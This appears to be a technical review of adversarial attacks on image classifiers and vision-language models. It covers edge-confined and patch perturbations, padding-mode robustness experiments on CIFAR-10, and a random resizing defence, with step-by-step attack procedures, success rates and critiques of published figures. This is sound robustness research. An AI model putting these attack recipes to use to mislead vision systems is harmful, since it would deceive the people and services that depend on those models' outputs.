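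They chose the edge because people tend to look at the centre of a picture and may overlook changes elsewhere, and because the research on padding and position suggested that the border can strongly influence a network. Their attack is white-box and untargeted, and computes a new perturbation for each image.

### Widening the border and shrinking the step

The method consists of two loops. The inner loop attacks a border of fixed width, and the outer loop widens the border and makes the changes smaller:

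1. Start with a border one pixel wide and a step of 10 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient for every pixel, and set it to zero outside the border.
3. Raise or lower each border value by one step, depending on the sign of its gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier's answer changes, up to 15 times.
5. If the answer has changed, stop if the image is similar enough to the original or the step has reached its minimum of 3.
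6. Otherwise, restore the original image, widen the border by one pixel, multiply the step by 0.75 (but never go below 3) and return to step 2.

The step shrinks from 10 to 7.5, 5.6, 4.2, 3.2 and then 3 at the sixth width. For the vision transformer, it starts at about 5 and stops at about 2.5. The attack can therefore discard a successful narrow border and look for a wider, fainter one.

### Success rates and the data behind them

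Alrasheedi and Zhong attacked the convolutional networks VGG16, VGG19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and two versions of EfficientNet. They adapted these networks to Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes such as "church", "golf ball" and "parachute". They tested the transformer on both Imagenette and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images that they enlarged to 224×224. They attacked only validation images that the network had classified correctly. The success rates below are averages over these eight set-ups.

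| Border width | Share of a 224×224 image | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 8.7% | 55.8% |
| 10 pixels | 17.1% | 81.6% |
| 20 pixels | 32.5% | 95.2% |
| 30 pixels | 46.4% | 97.5% |
| 40 pixels | 58.7% | 98.7% |

A 40-pixel border covers more than half of the image, so the wider borders are hardly confined to the edge. One set-up, the transformer on Tiny ImageNet, also raises the average for narrow borders. Attacks on it succeeded in about 99% of cases with borders under five pixels wide, so the other seven set-ups averaged only about 50% at five pixels.

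Alrasheedi and Zhong attribute the result on Tiny ImageNet to its larger number of classes, which gives the attack more possible wrong answers. The transformer was also less accurate there before the attack (74%, compared with 98.6% on Imagenette). If their explanation is right, success on the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, could be higher than on Imagenette. Success rates on the small datasets are therefore a poor guide to other tasks, though they do not necessarily overstate the attack's effectiveness.

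### How faint the changes are

To measure similarity, Alrasheedi and Zhong use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It depends on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change over all values in the image:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. The attack's similarity threshold in step 5 is 40 dB, which corresponds to an MSE of 6.5, or a change of about 2.5 out of 255 if the attacker alters every pixel equally.

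An edge-confined attack leaves most pixels unchanged, which lowers the average change across the image. At 40 dB, the typical change within the border can be 19 out of 255 if the border is one pixel wide, 8.6 if it is five pixels wide and 4.5 if it is 20. An attack on a narrow border can therefore meet the 40 dB threshold with changes above the common limit of 8/255.

The published averages show that some values changed by more than 8/255. Dividing the MSE by the mean absolute error gives an average change that gives more weight to larger changes and leaves out unchanged pixels. For the six convolutional networks, this average is between about 10/255 and 13/255, and the largest change must be at least that big.

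The printed algorithm sets no overall limit per pixel either. Fifteen steps of 10 could change a value by 150 in a one-pixel border, and fifteen steps of 3 could change it by 45 in a wide border. It also does nothing to keep the values between 0 and 255.

Alrasheedi and Zhong modified their algorithm to implement three other attacks for comparison: a 50×50 patch in the top left corner, a five-pixel frame and an attack on the whole image. For the patch and frame, they replaced the original pixels with random values before optimising. The table shows the results for VGG16, and its last column gives the PSNR calculated from each MSE.

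| Attack | Success rate | MSE | Reported PSNR | PSNR implied by MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-confined | 96% | 8.14 | 39.79 dB | 39.0 dB |
| Whole image | 99.5% | 19.4 | 36.26 dB | 35.3 dB |
| Frame | 96% | 1,039.9 | 40.01 dB | 18.0 dB |
| Patch | 88% | 595.4 | 38.86 dB | 20.4 dB |

If the reported errors are right, the ratios reported for the frame and patch must be wrong. Computing the ratio for each image and then averaging can raise it slightly, as in the first two rows, but hardly by 20 dB. The researchers may have compared the finished frame or patch with its random starting pattern instead of the original picture. The results for the other convolutional networks have similar mismatches. Correcting the ratios would favour the edge-confined attack. On VGG16, the reported ratios make it appear slightly more visible than the frame, although it was far fainter.

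Averaged over all eight set-ups, faint changes to a five-pixel border succeeded 55.8% of the time, compared with about 96% for the visible frame of the same width. The frame attack also had up to 50 steps instead of 15, so the difference is not due to visibility alone.

The comparison with the whole-image attack is less fair because that attack used a fixed step of 3. A single step changes every value by 3, which limits the PSNR to about 38.6 dB. On ResNet-50, the whole-image attack had an MSE of 9.9 and a mean absolute error of 2.9, so it must usually have succeeded on the first step. A smaller step might have produced a fainter perturbation than the edge-confined attack, which had a PSNR of 41.0 dB on this network.

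Heatmaps suggest that faint edge changes may work differently from frames. In two of three sample images, the frame became the most important region for the classifier. Successful edge changes instead shifted the heatmap to other regions, including unaltered areas inside the picture. Alrasheedi and Zhong suspect that the attack changes the contrast between parts of the image, but three examples are too few to test this.

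### Edge and centre at equal area

Alrasheedi and Zhong did not compare the edge with a central region of equal area, so their success rates, like those for visible frames, do not show that the edge is especially vulnerable.

*Regional Image Perturbation Reduces L_p Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that provides such a comparison, although with a different attack. The researchers restricted gradient-sign steps of about 1/255 to one of three regions: the outermost pixels, a central square or pixels scattered at random. Each region covered about 17%, 28% or 45% of a 224×224 ImageNet photograph. (The paper labels the borders 20, 34 and 58 pixels wide, which fits these areas only if each figure counts both sides together.) The researchers did not limit the size of the changes, so they could measure how much change each region needed.

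The experiments used AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. An attack counted as successful only if an image made with one network also misled another. The table gives the average l2 size of successful perturbations covering 17% of the image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network attacked → network tested | Centre | Random pixels | Border |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → VGG-16 | 6.55 | 8.11 | 9.86 |
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 5.33 | 7.41 | 10.1 |
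| VGG-16 → AlexNet | 4.01 | 5.20 | 6.07 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 3.41 | 4.43 | 4.64 |
| ResNet-50 → AlexNet | 3.54 | 4.59 | 4.77 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 2.79 | 3.81 | 4.32 |

The border needed 35–90% more change than the centre at this size. It also needed more at both larger sizes, for all six pairs of networks. Randomly chosen pixels also needed less change than the border in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

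The results varied widely between images, and these averages include only successful attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues report success rates only for the three regions combined, so the averages for different regions may cover different images. Still, the consistent direction of the differences between regions is good evidence that the edge is a relatively poor place to attack these convolutional networks.

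*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) tested visible 16×16 patches in different positions. Patches near the centre of the image were the most effective against ResNet-18, even in photographs whose main objects were in the corners, so the centre's advantage probably doesn't just reflect where photographers place objects. Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect more of the network's values, which matches the path counts from the research on foveation.

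More recently, *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) also described tests of three standard attacks restricted to central regions covering 25%, 50% and 75% of the pixels, using Inception v3 and 50 ImageNet images.

### What vision transformers reveal about padding

A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles and converts each tile into a list of numbers. It repeatedly combines these lists through attention, which computes averages over all tiles with weights that depend on the tiles' content. With the common tile size of 16×16, a 224×224 image divides exactly into 196 tiles, so the network needs no padding. It receives the position of each tile as a separate input.

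Alrasheedi and Zhong's attack nevertheless succeeded on 99.9% of the Imagenette pictures with the transformer, about the same as with ResNet-50, so an edge-confined attack does not need convolutional padding to succeed. Padding could still affect how well the attack works on convolutional networks, but measuring this would require attacking the same network with different padding modes, which they did not do.

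A simpler explanation for both types of network is that every part of the image influences the output to some extent, and an attacker can use gradients to combine many small influences. In a transformer with 16×16 tiles, even a one-pixel border overlaps 52 of the 196 tiles.

The results of Gu and colleagues support this view. Patches were about equally effective in every position against DeiT-tiny, a small vision transformer, even when the photographs had their main objects in the centre. Against a ResNet, patches were less effective at the edge than in the centre. If convolutional structure makes any difference here, it seems to make attacks from the edge harder.

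Alrasheedi and Zhong also conclude that vision transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks, but their data support this only weakly. The transformer's most extreme result comes from Tiny ImageNet, on which they tested no convolutional network. On Imagenette, ResNet-50 was more vulnerable than the transformer at narrow widths.

Gu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training transformers and ResNets of similar size with the same settings. They optimised one 16×16 patch, about 0.5% of the image, for each photograph. The patch misled ResNet-50 in 30.6% of cases and DeiT-small in 61.5%. Four patches raised the rates to 87.2% and 100%. When the changes were limited to 8/255, a single patch misled ResNet-18 in only 2.9% of cases and DeiT-tiny in 11.2%, so faint attacks need a larger area.

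They attribute the difference to attention, because an adversarial patch can draw a disproportionate share of it. Two other designs support this explanation. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to local groups of tiles, and Mixer-MLP, which uses tiles but no attention, were both about as robust as convolutional networks. The result for one transformer therefore does not apply to all transformers.

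Alignment with the tiles also matters. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at random instead of exactly over one tile, its success rate against DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. A border always has the same alignment, so an attacker who knows the input size can optimise for it.

### Vision-language models

Border-only attacks on vision-language models are hard to find in the literature of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent work, *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026), instead alters only two thin diagonal lines that form an X. On a 384×384 image, the lines contain 1,532 pixels (1.04% of the total), the same number as the image's outermost ring.

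The attack computes its changes from the gradients of a CLIP-style model, which represents pictures and text in a common form so that it can match them. It then feeds the altered pictures to other models. Hu and colleagues measured how often four such models chose the right label for 300 photographs from COCO.

| Model | Original pictures | Pictures with the X |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30% |
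| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 60.67% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 63.71% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 40.67% |

The altered pictures also disrupted models that produce text. The consistency of OpenFlamingo's captions, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 70.2% to 11.6%. One version of BLIP-2 correctly answered 63% of questions about the original pictures but only 18.75% of those about the altered ones.

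These changes are sparse but not faint. Hu and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 64/255) when they tested individual design choices. GPT-4o's average rating of how natural the pictures looked fell from 3.65 to between 2.71 and 2.89 on a four-point scale.

Moving the centre of the X or changing its angle made little difference, but altering more pixels made the attack much stronger. This resembles the result for patches on DeiT-tiny, and it makes it plausible that a one-pixel border would work. Hu and colleagues compared seven shapes with the same number of pixels, and the X had the highest success rate, so a border might work less well than an X.

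Scattered pixels may also be more effective than a continuous strip. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels anywhere in an image, either scattered or arranged in a row, column, diagonal or small square. Their search used only the models' output probabilities. Scattered pixels worked best against five of the six models (three vision-language models, a ResNet-50 and another convolutional classifier). Against ALIGN, a vision-language model with a convolutional image encoder, a 4×4 square worked best, causing errors in 99% of untargeted attacks.

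## Changing the padding mode: an experiment on CIFAR-10

To test whether padding affects robustness, Gavrikov and Keuper in 2023 trained and attacked networks that differed only in their padding. Zero padding was the most robust mode in networks trained on ordinary images. Adversarial training removed nearly all of its advantage over reflect and replicate padding, but circular padding remained much less robust.

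### The networks and the attacks

Gavrikov and Keuper trained ResNet-20, a small 20-layer ResNet designed for CIFAR-10. They used zero, reflect, replicate or circular padding in every convolution, with filters of 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 or 9×9. All the networks used "same" padding, which is one pixel wide for the smallest filters and four for the largest. They trained each combination of padding mode and filter size with ten random seeds, both on ordinary images and with adversarial training, for a total of 320 networks.

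They trained adversarially with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the full budget of 8/255 in a single step. They kept the version from each run that best withstood a stronger attack on the test images. Selecting on test data probably makes the scores slightly too high, but it does so for every padding mode.

They then attacked 1,000 test images with three methods:

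- APGD-CE is a white-box attack that repeatedly follows the gradient to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class.
- FAB is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The B stands for the classifier's decision boundary and has nothing to do with the image's edge.
- Square is the black-box random search described in the section on adversarial frames, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*.

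Each attack had a low budget (1/255 under an l-infinity limit or 0.1 under an l2 limit) and a high one (8/255 or 0.5).

APGD comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Older gradient attacks use a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make a weak network look robust. APGD adjusts the step itself:

1. Start with a step of twice the budget.
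2. Move the image in the direction that raises the loss, keeping some of the previous movement, and clip the result to the budget.
3. At set checkpoints, halve the step if fewer than 75% of the recent moves raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, continue from the best image so far.

The cross-entropy loss can also hinder the attack. When the network assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, the gradient is close to zero and no longer guides the attack. Croce and Hein therefore added a second version of APGD, whose loss divides the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant does not change this loss.

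Their benchmark, AutoAttack, combines both versions of APGD with FAB and Square. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. They tested 49 published defences without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of them, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13.

### Accuracy on clean and attacked images

The first table gives the results after ordinary training. Each cell shows accuracy on unaltered images, followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

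| Filter | Zero | Reflect | Replicate | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 90.26% / 8.52% | 90.15% / 5.79% | 90.13% / 4.90% | 90.10% / 4.69% |
| 5×5 | 90.14% / 17.69% | 89.67% / 12.33% | 89.82% / 11.12% | 89.66% / 10.44% |
| 7×7 | 89.36% / 29.06% | 88.47% / 24.35% | 88.52% / 24.55% | 88.49% / 17.86% |
| 9×9 | 88.22% / 39.18% | 87.25% / 34.81% | 87.03% / 36.39% | 87.50% / 30.52% |

Zero padding had the highest robust accuracy at every filter size, beating the next-best mode by 2.7 to 5.4 points. The second table gives the results after adversarial training.

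| Filter | Zero | Reflect | Replicate | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 71.84% / 36.88% | 73.11% / 36.82% | 70.79% / 35.91% | 69.17% / 32.09% |
| 5×5 | 73.72% / 37.48% | 73.08% / 37.12% | 74.02% / 37.30% | 71.34% / 32.34% |
| 7×7 | 73.86% / 37.42% | 73.10% / 37.26% | 73.89% / 37.08% | 67.33% / 30.16% |
| 9×9 | 73.51% / 37.49% | 73.90% / 37.25% | 72.24% / 36.89% | 71.53% / 31.09% |

The robust accuracies in the two tables are not comparable. Gavrikov and Keuper do not state the budget for these scores, but they report that networks without adversarial training fell below chance level under the high budget. The first table must therefore use the low budget, while the second is consistent with the high one. The 39.18% for 9×9 filters measures accuracy under changes of about 1/255, not 8/255.

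With 3×3 filters and adversarial training, zero padding was 0.06 points more accurate than reflect padding under attack, a difference of less than one image in 1,000. Reflect padding was 1.27 points more accurate on clean images, which Gavrikov and Keuper consider a reason to try it. But that advantage did not hold across filter sizes. On clean images, reflect padding beat zero padding with 3×3 and 9×9 filters and lost with 5×5 and 7×7, while replicate padding won with 5×5 and 7×7 and lost with the other two. Much of this pattern may be chance, since there is no obvious reason for filter size to produce it and the tables don't report variation between runs.

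Circular padding's deficit is much harder to dismiss. After adversarial training, its robust accuracy was 4.8 to 7.3 points lower than zero padding's, and it also had the lowest clean accuracy at every filter size.

Enlarging the filters made more difference than changing the padding mode, but only after ordinary training. Under the low l-infinity budget, accuracy against APGD-CE was 28.64 points higher with 9×9 filters than with 3×3 filters. A 9×9 filter has nine times as many weights as a 3×3 filter and also needs wider padding, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the filters caused the gain rather than the padding, but note that Huang and colleagues found no benefit from larger filters in an earlier study of residual networks.

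*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) found that networks with very large filters did well on other kinds of robustness. One of them, RepLKNet-31B, matched or beat a large vision transformer on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel. This result doesn't measure robustness to optimised perturbations, and it concerns filter size, not padding mode.

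### What a combined score can hide

Under adversarial training, the ranking of the padding modes depends on how the attacks are combined. Zero padding was the most robust mode against APGD-CE under the l-infinity limit, and also against AutoAttack. But when Gavrikov and Keuper averaged over all attacks and both limits, zero padding was never the best. Reflect padding came first with 3×3 and 9×9 filters, and replicate padding came first with the other two filter sizes.

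They attribute the difference to the order in which AutoAttack runs its attacks. It starts with APGD-CE and runs the later attacks only on images that the model still classifies correctly, so the remaining set may be too small to reveal differences between padding modes.

The order of the attacks cannot be the explanation, because an image counts as broken whichever attack breaks it. In their results for zero padding with 3×3 filters and adversarial training, APGD-CE alone left 40.22% of images correctly classified, FAB alone left 37.62% and Square alone left 44.59%. The AutoAttack score was 36.88%. The other attacks lower the score by another 3.34 points if APGD-CE runs first and by only 0.74 points if FAB does, but the final score is the same.

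The worst-case rule hides the differences. A weak attack affects the combined score only through images that every stronger attack failed to break. In Croce and Hein's tests of a well-known adversarially trained network, the two versions of APGD left 44.75% and 44.28% of its answers correct, FAB left 44.75% and Square 53.10%, while all four together left 44.04%. A padding mode could make such a network several points more resistant to Square without noticeably changing the combined score.

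For security, the worst case is usually the right measure, since an attacker who can run all four methods needs only one to succeed. An average weights weak and strong attacks equally. Separate scores are still useful for studying padding, as Gavrikov and Keuper recommend, and they matter in practice if the attacker can only query the model.

### Where the changes fall

Gavrikov and Keuper also examined which pixels the attacks changed. For successful high-budget attacks on networks with 3×3 filters, they averaged the size of the change at each pixel and plotted the averages from left to right across the image.

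| Training | Limit and attack | Changes near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l-infinity, APGD-CE | Larger than elsewhere |
| Ordinary | l-infinity, FAB | Somewhat larger |
| Ordinary | l-infinity, Square | Much smaller |
| Ordinary | l2 | Mostly smaller than in the centre, but APGD-CE shows a rise at the edge with reflect and replicate padding |
| Adversarial | l-infinity | Nearly even, with slight irregularities in every mode except circular |
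| Adversarial | l2 | Irregularities with reflect, replicate and circular padding |

The pattern from top to bottom was similar but less symmetrical, with larger changes towards the lower edge. Uneven padding could contribute to this, and so could the way people photograph objects standing on the ground.

Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the irregularities to padding, because they occur where a filter overlaps the padded area. Square and APGD-CE produced opposite patterns on the same networks, so the attack's design must matter too. Square always places its squares entirely inside the image. On a 32-pixel-wide image, an 8-pixel square has 25 possible horizontal positions. Eight of them cover any given column in the middle, but only one covers the outermost column. Under an l2 limit, the edge therefore changes less.

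Under an l-infinity limit, the placement of the squares should not matter in this way. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, the attack starts with vertical stripes that move every value up or down by the maximum allowed, and later steps mostly reverse the direction. A change can be smaller only where a pixel is nearly black or white, because values can't leave the valid range. If such pixels are more common at the edges of CIFAR-10 images, they could explain some of the drop, but Gavrikov and Keuper did not check this.

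Large changes at the edge also do not show that the edge caused the error. Under an l-infinity limit, changing one pixel does not reduce how much the others can change, so an attack may alter edge pixels that hardly affect the classifier's answer. Under an l2 limit, changing one pixel more leaves less change for the others, and there the changes were mainly in the centre. This agrees with Ozbulak and colleagues, who found that attacks restricted to the border need more change than attacks on the centre.

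The differences in robustness do not follow the edge patterns either. After ordinary training, the distribution of changes had a similar shape across padding modes in most settings, although zero padding was clearly the most robust. Gavrikov and Keuper did not run a direct test, which would involve restoring the original edge pixels in each successful adversarial image and counting how often the correct answer returns.

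Instead, they used heatmaps from LayerCAM, a method that estimates how much each position in a feature map supports the predicted class. They attacked networks with 3×3 filters using l-infinity APGD-CE, then subtracted the heatmap of each original image from that of its attacked version.

- After ordinary training, the heatmaps of zero-padded networks shifted towards the centre under both budgets.
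- With the other three modes, some of the shift went to the edges under the low budget and nearly all of it under the high one. The shift was weaker for circular padding than for reflect and replicate.
- After adversarial training, the heatmaps shifted towards the edges in every mode, most strongly with circular padding.

Gavrikov and Keuper interpret these shifts as showing which part of the image the attack targets. But a LayerCAM heatmap shows which regions support the predicted label, and after a successful attack that label is wrong. Objects in CIFAR-10 are usually in the centre and still provide evidence for the correct class, so support for a wrong class may well come from the surroundings. These maps, like the heatmaps of framed photographs, have only 8×8 positions, too few to isolate the outermost pixels.

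### Networks without padding

If padding creates a weakness at the edge, removing the padding might help. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this with 3×3 filters and three networks per setting. Without padding, the feature maps shrink, so the output of a ResNet block is smaller than the input that must be added to it. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore surrounded the output with zeros just before the addition. The outer rim of the sum then contains only the block's input, so the border may still be distinguishable in these networks.

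The final feature maps shrank from 8×8 to 4×4. To compensate, two variants started from larger images of 48×48 pixels. One upscaled the picture, and the other used outpainting, in which a generative network plausibly extends the scene beyond its edges. The table shows accuracy under l-infinity attacks.

| Training | Network | Clean | APGD-CE | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Zero padding | 90.26% | 15.23% | 13.87% | 57.55% |
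| Ordinary | No padding | 87.19% | 9.80% | 13.47% | 49.47% |
| Adversarial | Zero padding | 71.84% | 40.22% | 37.62% | 44.59% |
| Adversarial | No padding | 67.40% | 38.60% | 35.93% | 41.50% |
| Adversarial | No padding, upscaled | 47.80% | 31.50% | 28.00% | 31.03% |
| Adversarial | No padding, outpainted | 40.62% | 29.00% | 24.80% | 26.27% |

The table omits the results for the two enlarged variants after ordinary training because the published figures are unreliable. Both the workshop paper and the preprint report identical figures for the two variants in all seven columns, including 89.69% on clean images, 0.20% under APGD-CE and 0.00% under FAB. Since the variants differ by several points after adversarial training, at least one of these rows was probably copied by mistake. According to the text, both variants recovered most of the lost clean accuracy and failed completely against every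 attack except Square.

Removing padding lowered accuracy in every setting. The smaller final maps are one likely reason, since a 4×4 map has a quarter as many positions as an 8×8 map. Pixels near the edge also have much less influence without padding, as the path counts in the traffic-light section showed.

After adversarial training, the loss seems to be more in general accuracy than in robustness. Against FAB, the padded network kept about 52% of its clean accuracy and the unpadded one about 53%. The upscaled and outpainted variants kept 59% and 61%, though their clean accuracy was much lower.

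Enlarging a picture from 32×32 to 48×48 gives an attacker 2.25 times as many pixels to change, each within the same l-infinity budget. Gavrikov and Keuper consider this too small a difference to explain the collapse after ordinary training. Another possible explanation for upscaling is that the enlarged pictures contain no finer detail than the originals, so the network never learns how to treat the fine detail that an attacker can add. For outpainting, Gavrikov and Keuper found that the generative network also altered the original part of the picture and the overall image statistics. Neither variant therefore isolates the effect of removing the padding.

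### Running time and the limits of the experiment

The padding mode also affects speed. Gavrikov and Keuper timed a convolution with 32 filters of size 3×3 on a single 32×32 input, using an A100 graphics processor and averaging over 10,000 trials.

| Padding | Padding alone | Padding and convolution | Extra time compared with zero padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 21.87 µs | 55.65 µs | – |
| Replicate | 10.10 µs | 74.04 µs | 33% |
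| Reflect | 12.55 µs | 76.86 µs | 38% |
| Circular | 56.96 µs | 132.60 µs | 138% |

Zero padding was slower than reflect and replicate padding when run as a separate operation but fastest when combined with the convolution, presumably because the software has an optimised routine for it. The measurements come from a 2022 version of PyTorch and a single small image, so the percentages may differ for large batches or newer software.

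The experiment covers only one dataset and one small architecture. Gavrikov and Keuper expect similar results on other common datasets, including ImageNet, because the objects in those images are usually centred too. They think results could differ for less carefully framed photographs. The results may also depend on image size, because padding affects a much larger share of a 32×32 image than of a 224×224 one.

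### Related tests on other networks

Few studies, if any, appear to have repeated this experiment on larger images or newer architectures. Li and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP, but they added padding around the input image rather than varying the padding inside the network.

Singla, Ge and colleagues had already examined a closely related question in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021), although Gavrikov and Keuper believed that nobody had studied padding and robustness before them. The theory in the 2021 paper may explain the poor results of circular padding. It concerns circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. Circular padding makes a convolution treat all such shifts alike.

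Their simplest example has two images, each with d pixels. One has a single bright dot of value 1 on a background of 0, and the other has a dark dot of value −1 in the same place. An ordinary linear classifier can place its boundary halfway between them, so an attacker needs an l2 change of 1 to reach it. A linear classifier that must give the same answer wherever the dot is can use only the sum of all pixels. The attacker can bring that sum to zero by changing every pixel by 1/d, a change with an l2 size of 1/√d. For a 32×32 image, that is about 0.03 instead of 1.

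Singla and colleagues proved a similar result for an idealised, infinitely wide convolutional network. In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, making a convolutional network less shift-invariant made it more robust. On larger datasets, they found that ResNet and VGG were less robust than AlexNet and transformers, but those networks differ in many ways besides shift invariance. The theory does not explain why zero padding beat reflect and replicate padding after ordinary training. ResNet-20's downsampling also prevents it from being fully shift-invariant, even with circular padding.

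Circular padding does help with a different kind of robustness, consistency under shifts. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), networks with circular padding and a new downsampling method classified every circularly shifted copy of an image the same way, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Such consistency is therefore not evidence of resistance to attacks.

Research on certified robustness, which aims to prove that no change within an l2 budget can alter a network's answer, has continued to compare zero and circular padding. Many of the networks in this research are 1-Lipschitz, which means the distance between two outputs is never greater than the distance between the inputs. A small change therefore cannot reverse the result if the correct class leads by a wide enough margin. Circular padding simplifies the mathematics, because a Fourier transform turns a circular convolution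 into separate matrix multiplications. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) takes a fast method for computing how much a layer with circular padding can amplify a change in its input, and extends it to zero padding.

The evidence from these networks mostly favours zero padding. In *LOT* (2022), switching from circular to zero padding significantly improved results. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a similar benefit from surrounding each layer's input with zeros before a circular convolution, which stops opposite edges of the image from mixing directly. The guarantee still holds with the extra zeros.

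*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) instead credits circular padding with part of its robust network's resilience. But that network and the zero-padded one it was compared with also used different forms of pooling, so the result does not isolate the effect of padding.

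## Random resizing and padding before classification, and its defeat

Padding can also serve as a defence. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resize the input image by a random amount and place it at a random position on a background of zeros, leaving the padding inside the network unchanged. An attacker therefore can't know exactly which pixels the network will receive. The defence did well against attacks that didn't account for it and came second in a 2017 contest, but in 2018 another group reduced its accuracy to zero.

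Random resizing and padding is meant to counter faint perturbations spread over the whole image. The original experiments did not include adversarial frames or perturbations confined to the edges, so they provide little evidence about attacks on the border.

### How the defence works

The defence adds two steps before an ordinary classifier:

1. Choose a whole number s from 299 to 330 at random, and resize the 299×299 image to s×s.
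2. Place the result at a random position on a 331×331 background of zeros.

The classifier then processes the 331×331 image as usual. It needs no retraining, and the extra steps take very little computation. The zeros cover about 18% of the input when s is 299 and less than 1% when s is 330.

An image of width s fits into a row of 331 pixels in 331 − s + 1 = 332 − s positions. The same is true vertically, so each size has (332 − s)² placements. That is 33² = 1,089 for the smallest size and 2² = 4 for the largest. The total number of patterns is

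33² + 32² + ... + 2² = (33 × 34 × 67)/6 − 1 = 12,529 − 1 = 12,528

These patterns are not equally likely, because the defence chooses the size first. Each of the four placements at size 330 has a probability of 1 in 128, while each of the 1,089 placements at size 299 has a probability of 1 in 34,848.

Xie and colleagues expected the defence to work because attacks that take many gradient steps tend to overfit. The perturbation fits one network and one exact alignment of pixels so closely that a slight transformation can make it fail. An attacker could allow for a fixed transformation, but Xie and colleagues argued that the attacker could not allow for one chosen at random after the attack.

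They tested four networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four had classified correctly, so accuracy without the defence was 100% by design. Random resizing and padding lowered it to 97.3% for Inception-v3, 98.3% for the 101-layer ResNet-v2, 99.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2, and 99.2% for an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training. In ensemble adversarial training, the training images include adversarial examples made using other networks as well as the network itself.

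### Attackers who know more

Xie and colleagues used three attack methods. The single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changed each pixel value by 2, 5 or 10 out of 255. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) take many steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction, and C&W raises a wrong class's score above the correct one's while keeping the l2 norm of the change small.

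They combined these methods with three levels of knowledge:

- In the vanilla attack, the attacker ignores the defence and attacks the original network.
- In the single-pattern attack, the attacker knows about the defence but prepares for only one pattern, an image at its original size in the centre of the background.
- In the ensemble-pattern attack, the attacker looks for one perturbation that works on 21 patterns. These consist of four sizes (299, 307, 315 and 323), each placed in the four corners and the centre, plus one image enlarged to fill the whole background.

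The ensemble-pattern attack needed so much computation that they ran it on only 500 of the images. The table shows the accuracy of Inception-v3.

| Attack | No defence, vanilla | Defence, vanilla | Defence, single-pattern | Defence, ensemble-pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, 5/255 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
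| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The defence raised accuracy under the C&W attack from 0% to 96.9% when the attacker ignored it. Preparing for one resizing and padding pattern did not help the attacker, but preparing for 21 reduced accuracy to 62.9%. Only 20 of those are among the defence's 12,528 patterns, because the defence never enlarges the image to 331 pixels. The attacker therefore reduced the defence's accuracy by about a third by preparing for about 0.16% of its patterns.

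Accuracy under C&W was only 0.6% on the 21 patterns. The attack easily found perturbations that worked on all of them at once, but these often failed on other patterns.

The other networks showed the same drop under C&W, though the adversarially trained one lost less.

| Network with the defence | Vanilla | Single-pattern | Ensemble-pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
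| ResNet-v2-101 | 97.1% | 97.0% | 74.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 97.7% | 97.9% | 68.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

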